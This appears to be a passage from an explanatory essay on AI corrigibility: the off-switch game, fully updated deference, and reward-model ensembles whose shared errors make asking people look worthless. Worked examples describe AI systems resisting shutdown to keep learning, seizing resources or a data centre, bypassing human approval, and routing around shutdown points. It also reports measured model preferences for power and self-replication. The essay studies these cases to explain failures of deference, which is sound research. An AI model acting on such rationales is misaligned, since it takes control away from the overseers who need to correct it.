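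n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of frontier models made the errors more varied, but the three frontier models still had the most accurate majority vote. A set of hypotheses can thus be better at choosing answers and worse at expressing doubt.

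Part of the cause is that the ensemble members share a network. The ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) has ten heads on one shared network, and the heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which studies models of robot motion, notes that the spread of such heads can't express uncertainty that the shared network doesn't capture. Replacing five heads with five separately trained networks roughly halved the gap between the errors and the spread, though the separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters.

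Disagreement between models can also be a less reliable sign of error far from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement between predictive models correlated with their errors at 0.678 in situations like those in training, but at only 0.027 in randomly generated ones. These models predict what will happen rather than what people value, but a value model may have the same problem when an AI first gets a chance to gain power.

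### How shared errors make asking look worthless

Suppose an AI treats five reward models as equally likely hypotheses about human values. They score taking over a data centre at between 0.8 and 1.2, and leaving it alone at 0. Since the takeover is best under all five, the AI calculates that even a perfect answer about which model is right would have no value. That is correct if people would approve of the takeover. But the five models may agree only because none of them reflects the fact that people would object to it.

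The AI can't tell these cases apart by examining the scores more closely, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If we raise the true quality and lower every model's error by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same. Five scores near 1 could therefore come from a true quality of 1 with small errors, or from a true quality of −10 with a shared error of about 11.

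If the AI gives a 5% probability to the second possibility, asking is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 instead of nothing. The 5% has to come from outside the ensemble, such as from checking the ensemble's scores against people's judgements in similar cases.

Such checks can require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to bound an ensemble's error on maths problems, where they could verify the answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids the need for this data by assuming that measured uncertainty limits how wrong a reward can be, but that assumption fails when models share errors.

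Searching for good plans makes the problem worse, because the plan with the highest score is often one that the ensemble overrates. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the bound on the expected overestimate from such errors grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of plans considered. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 raises the bound by about 73%. Long training can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against an ensemble of evaluators improved at first, but its accuracy on maths problems later fell while its reward kept rising.

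An AI that consults people only when its hypotheses about their values conflict might therefore ask about the format of an answer but not about taking over a data centre.

### Measured attitudes to power

Researchers have also measured language models' attitudes to power by asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in pairs drawn from a set of 500 written outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with a model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

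Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' fitted utilities. Models at every level of capability moderately favoured non-coercive power. More capable models tended to disfavour coercive power strongly, though some still favoured it. For outcomes in which the AI spreads copies of itself or similar systems, the match between utilities and scores was above 50% in some models. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, and disliked large changes most. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

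These results concern the preferences a model expresses, which may differ from its beliefs about what people want. A model could prefer an outcome that gives AI more power because that outcome also helps people, or because similar statements were common in its training data. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities only partly predict behaviour.

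The fitted utilities also can't serve as a posterior over human values. Mazeika and colleagues give each utility a mean and a variance, but the variance reflects how consistently the model answers. They assume that utilities vary independently, so the distribution can't represent the possibility that people object to every outcome in which an AI takes control. That is the kind of uncertainty that would make it valuable for an AI to ask first.

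Reward models are closer to beliefs about people, since they are meant to predict human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. The researchers used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

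Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, 2.33 of the ten top-scoring words in the Llama-based models were about achievement or freedom, compared with none in the Gemma-based models. Llama-based models also ranked words about authority higher, but as answers for both the best thing ever and the worst, so this is hard to read as approval.

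Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical human comparisons. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test with Qwen, another family of language models, gaps remained even after 100,000. The learned values therefore depended partly on the starting network, and an ensemble built on one such network could share its biases. However, we can't tell from a high score for "freedom" whether a reward model would favour an AI that avoids shutdown.

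Shutdown tests come closer to measuring the choices in the theorems, but they usually record only what a model does, not why. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small language model choose between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios. The paper warns that choosing to continue doesn't show that the model has a goal of self-preservation. The model might continue because it has that goal, because it believes people want the task finished, or because it is imitating text. Only the second explanation involves a belief about human values, which a person's answer could correct.

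### A direct test

Researchers don't appear to have tested a learned value posterior directly on choices about power. They could train a Bayesian reward model and several ensembles on ordinary preference data, with some ensembles built on different starting networks. They would then write pairs of scenarios in which an AI achieves the same result, but in only one does it take control, gather extra resources or avoid shutdown. People who didn't contribute to the training data would judge each pair.

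For each scenario, the researchers would calculate the probability that taking power is best, the mean reward of taking power, and the value of asking. They could test for symmetry by varying the number of ways the AI can stay on. If the rewards are independent and symmetric, and the AI will learn them before choosing among those ways, the probability that staying on is best should rise from 1/2 with one way to 10/11 with ten. If the model has learned that people object to every way of staying on for the same reason, adding more ways should make little difference.

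People's judgements would also reveal errors that the models share. Suppose each of five reward models misses 20% of the cases in which people object. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same objection in about 0.03% of those cases. If they all missed it in 10%, the ensemble would calculate that asking is worthless in many cases where people would have said no. The researchers could then add comparisons about control to the training data and repeat the test on new scenarios to see whether the models generalise beyond the examples they were trained on.

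## What if gaining power changes whether people can correct the agent?

If an AI's value hypotheses share an error, people can limit the damage as long as they can still correct the AI. The delayed specification game assumes they can. In Theorem 2.7, the assistant learns the reward after a delay, whatever state it has reached. This assumption is reasonable for a driver waiting for passengers, because they will want a car whatever the driver does. It is less reasonable for an AI that could lock its operators out, and Turner and colleagues call their model of the person simplistic.

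If gaining power only means that people take longer to tell the agent what they want, a patient agent has little reason to avoid it. Suppose the agent in the corridor earns nothing while it waits to be told, and γ is 0.99. With three rooms and an average wait of 10 steps, waiting is worth 0.68. Now suppose the agent can take control of six more rooms, but doing so raises the average wait to 30 steps. The best of nine rooms is worth 0.9 on average, and discounting for the longer wait reduces this to 0.69, so the agent takes the extra rooms. A lower chance of ever learning the reward deters the agent more, because patience doesn't make up for it.

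### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known argument that an uncertain agent would let people correct it. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, while being off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

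A rational person allows the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting gives the robot the larger of U and 0. Its incentive to defer is therefore

average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0. The formula is the value of asking when the only actions are going ahead and stopping, so it is zero if every value hypothesis favours going ahead.

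Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, gives a simple example that Neth (2025) works through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the booking and waits, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. If Rob's range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so Rob still defers but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

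The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence about U. If it models being switched off as a random event, waiting is a mixture of acting and being off, so waiting can't be better than both.

People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

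σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's approval closely follows the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A robot that is certain of U should defer only to a person who never makes a mistake.

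Making an AI as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that its average payoff was highest when that uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges an important limitation, which is that its robot can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide what to do.

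### Learning by watching

This limitation leads to the problem of *fully updated deference*. If an AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it loses that reason to defer once it learns what they know. An AI that expects to learn this anyway may also have a reason to resist correction now.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips are wrong, but can't tell which of the other two theories is right. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they actually want, which is better than guessing as long as they achieve more than half of what the AI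 could.

But the AI can also refuse to be shut down, keep studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it. If the AI is more capable than people, this is the best option by its own calculation. In an exchange with Russell included in the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that the AI needn't become certain before it acts. It will stop investigating once further evidence isn't worth gathering. Because it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself until then.

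The room example shows how much depends on where the agent gets its information. Suppose the agent is very patient and has three rooms to choose from. If it leaves people in control, they will certainly tell it the rewards. If it takes control of six more rooms, it learns the rewards only with probability q. An agent that learns them gets the best of nine rooms, worth 0.9 on average, and one that doesn't gets 0.5. Taking power is therefore worth

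0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

| What the agent does | Rooms | Chance of learning the rewards | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays correctable | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Takes power, and can learn only if people still reach it | 9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Takes power, and can also learn by watching people | 9 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The agent doesn't take power in the first case where it could, but does in the second. The threshold is q = 0.625. Adding rooms lowers the threshold, but never below 0.5, because even unlimited rooms are worth at most 1 to an agent that learns the rewards and 0.5 to one that doesn't.

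The agent starts with the same uncertainty in every row. It holds back only when it needs people's cooperation to resolve that uncertainty. This dependence is likely to weaken as AI systems get better at inferring what people want from records of their words and actions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on the agent's other sources of information as well as on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated.

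Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved a closely related result in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version of the game, the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. The pair can do as well as possible with the AI always deferring if the person's observations include all the relevant information in the AI's, and with the AI never deferring if the reverse is true. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because only the person knows her preferences, but full updating turns it into the second.

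### Is the resistance a mistake?

Defenders of value uncertainty can reply that the agent in the last row of the table may be doing the right thing. It is trying to maximise what people value, so if its beliefs are accurate, people also get 0.86 instead of 0.75. If shutting it down would be better for people, the agent must have a false belief. The problem is then a bad prior or bad reasoning, which would cause trouble in almost any design.

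Russell similarly argues, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, that the paperclip AI goes wrong because its prior rules out everything except paperclips and staples, and that no sensible designer would choose such a prior. He adds that if the AI's final values were slightly wrong but it still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, that would probably be far better than people could manage on their own.

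The difficulty with this defence is that designers want an off switch because they may have made such a mistake. An AI that has taken in all the evidence acts on whatever values its prior and learning rule led it to. People hardly need to correct it if these reliably lead to the right values, but if they don't, its earlier uncertainty won't make it accept correction. Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect learning rule would therefore produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge, not one they could correct. He also expects any rule we currently know how to write down to end up far from human values.

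The room example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose people would resent losing control, so that every room is worth 0.3 less to them after a takeover. An agent that knows about the resentment values taking power at 0.56 and staying correctable at 0.75, so it stays correctable. An agent whose hypotheses all leave out the resentment still values taking power at 0.86, so it takes power, and people get 0.56 instead of 0.75. Watching people for longer doesn't help this agent, because none of its hypotheses allow their complaints to be about the takeover itself. Its designers could have added such a hypothesis if it had stayed correctable.

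Russell also replies that refusing shutdown in order to keep observing is itself an action that people might object to, since the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that waiting is harmless, it should ask about that too. In the room example, a 20% chance that people would resent the takeover by 0.6 lowers the takeover's value from 0.86 to 0.74, just enough to make the agent hold back. This reply works only if the agent considers such resentment possible and gives it enough weight.

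The defence rebuts the claim that full updating is harmful in itself. But it is less reassuring for an AI whose beliefs come from training data, because learned value models share errors. Uncertainty could still be useful while an AI still has much it can learn. It could also prevent some crude disasters, since an AI with real doubts about what people want is unlikely to doubt that they want to stay alive.

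### Deference when people and AIs make mistakes

An agent with no other source of information may still decline to defer. Neth returns to Rob, whose beliefs about the booking range from −10 to 90, and supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, since Rob might mishear her or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. If this happens with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once ε is above about 1.2%.

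At 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then doing whatever seems best is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore welcome information from people and still ignore their instructions. For any error rate above zero, some agent is confident enough not to defer, so designers still have to worry about the agent's prior.

Neth also questions whether AI systems will always want to learn. The earlier claim that expecting to learn never lowers a state's value assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that don't assign precise probabilities, sometimes prefer to avoid free information. An expected-utility maximiser can also prefer to avoid it if it doubts that it will update by Bayes' rule. Such doubts are reasonable, because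 exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in large problems.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the trade-off to two probabilities: that the person prefers the agent's action to switching the agent off, and that the person will act rationally. Suppose mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and an irrational person always picks the worse option. Then an agent that is 90% sure which option is better should defer only if the person acts rationally more than 90% of the time.

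Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the AI has. In an example from Garber and colleagues, someone wants an AI to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether it has code for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
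| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking. The AI then bypasses her on old code even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

Garber and colleagues prove that telling people more, or letting the AI see less, can make the AI defer less often, so neither is a reliable remedy. Letting people and the AI exchange a limited amount of information can also have this effect.

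The original game also lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds with two possible actions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot infers that this action is bad. But the other might be good, so the robot stays on to ask about it in the next round. If the person can also answer "wait", the robot can take "shut down" to mean that neither action is worth taking, and it has no reason to refuse. But asking before every step takes up people's time, so under the best policy the robot will sometimes act without asking. These failures are fairly mild, since a robot that stays on against instructions usually pauses or asks again rather than taking the action the person rejected.

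*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines a robot that learns a person's utility from her choices. The paper proves that if the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she is only partly rational, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. A standard reward model, which gives each answer a single score, doesn't meet this condition.

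The way developers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. If someone has to choose between two options she can't compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot that assumes she can always rank her options will interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

### Deference that doesn't rest on beliefs

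The designers may also have made an error in the AI's model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the AI thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then believes the risky action is best either way, so it ignores both the person's advice and a later order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the error occurs when the true value is −50, and these cases alone lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the highest possible payoff of 2.

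Carey then supposes that designers hard-wire the AI to obey shutdown orders. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path. The outcome is worth 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can find a route that avoids the point where people can shut it down, the faulty version takes that route.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large enough, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the AI expects from continuing, it has no reason to avoid the button, but a tiny benefit from avoiding it can change the AI's choice. In Carey's example, that benefit comes from finding another use for the button's parts.

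Other researchers have tried to make deference part of the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and building one is a difficult open problem. It instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates to it. Nayebi adapts the game of Garber and colleagues, and counts the off switch as working only if an order to switch off would really leave the AI off.

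Benavoli and colleagues likewise give shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks, so no amount of success at a task can make up for evading shutdown. In the room example, an agent that gave the same priority to staying correctable would refuse the nine rooms no matter how likely it was to learn their rewards. But Benavoli and colleagues warn that this priority would be hard for an AI to learn from preference data, because whether a person prefers shutdown depends on the instruction she has just given.
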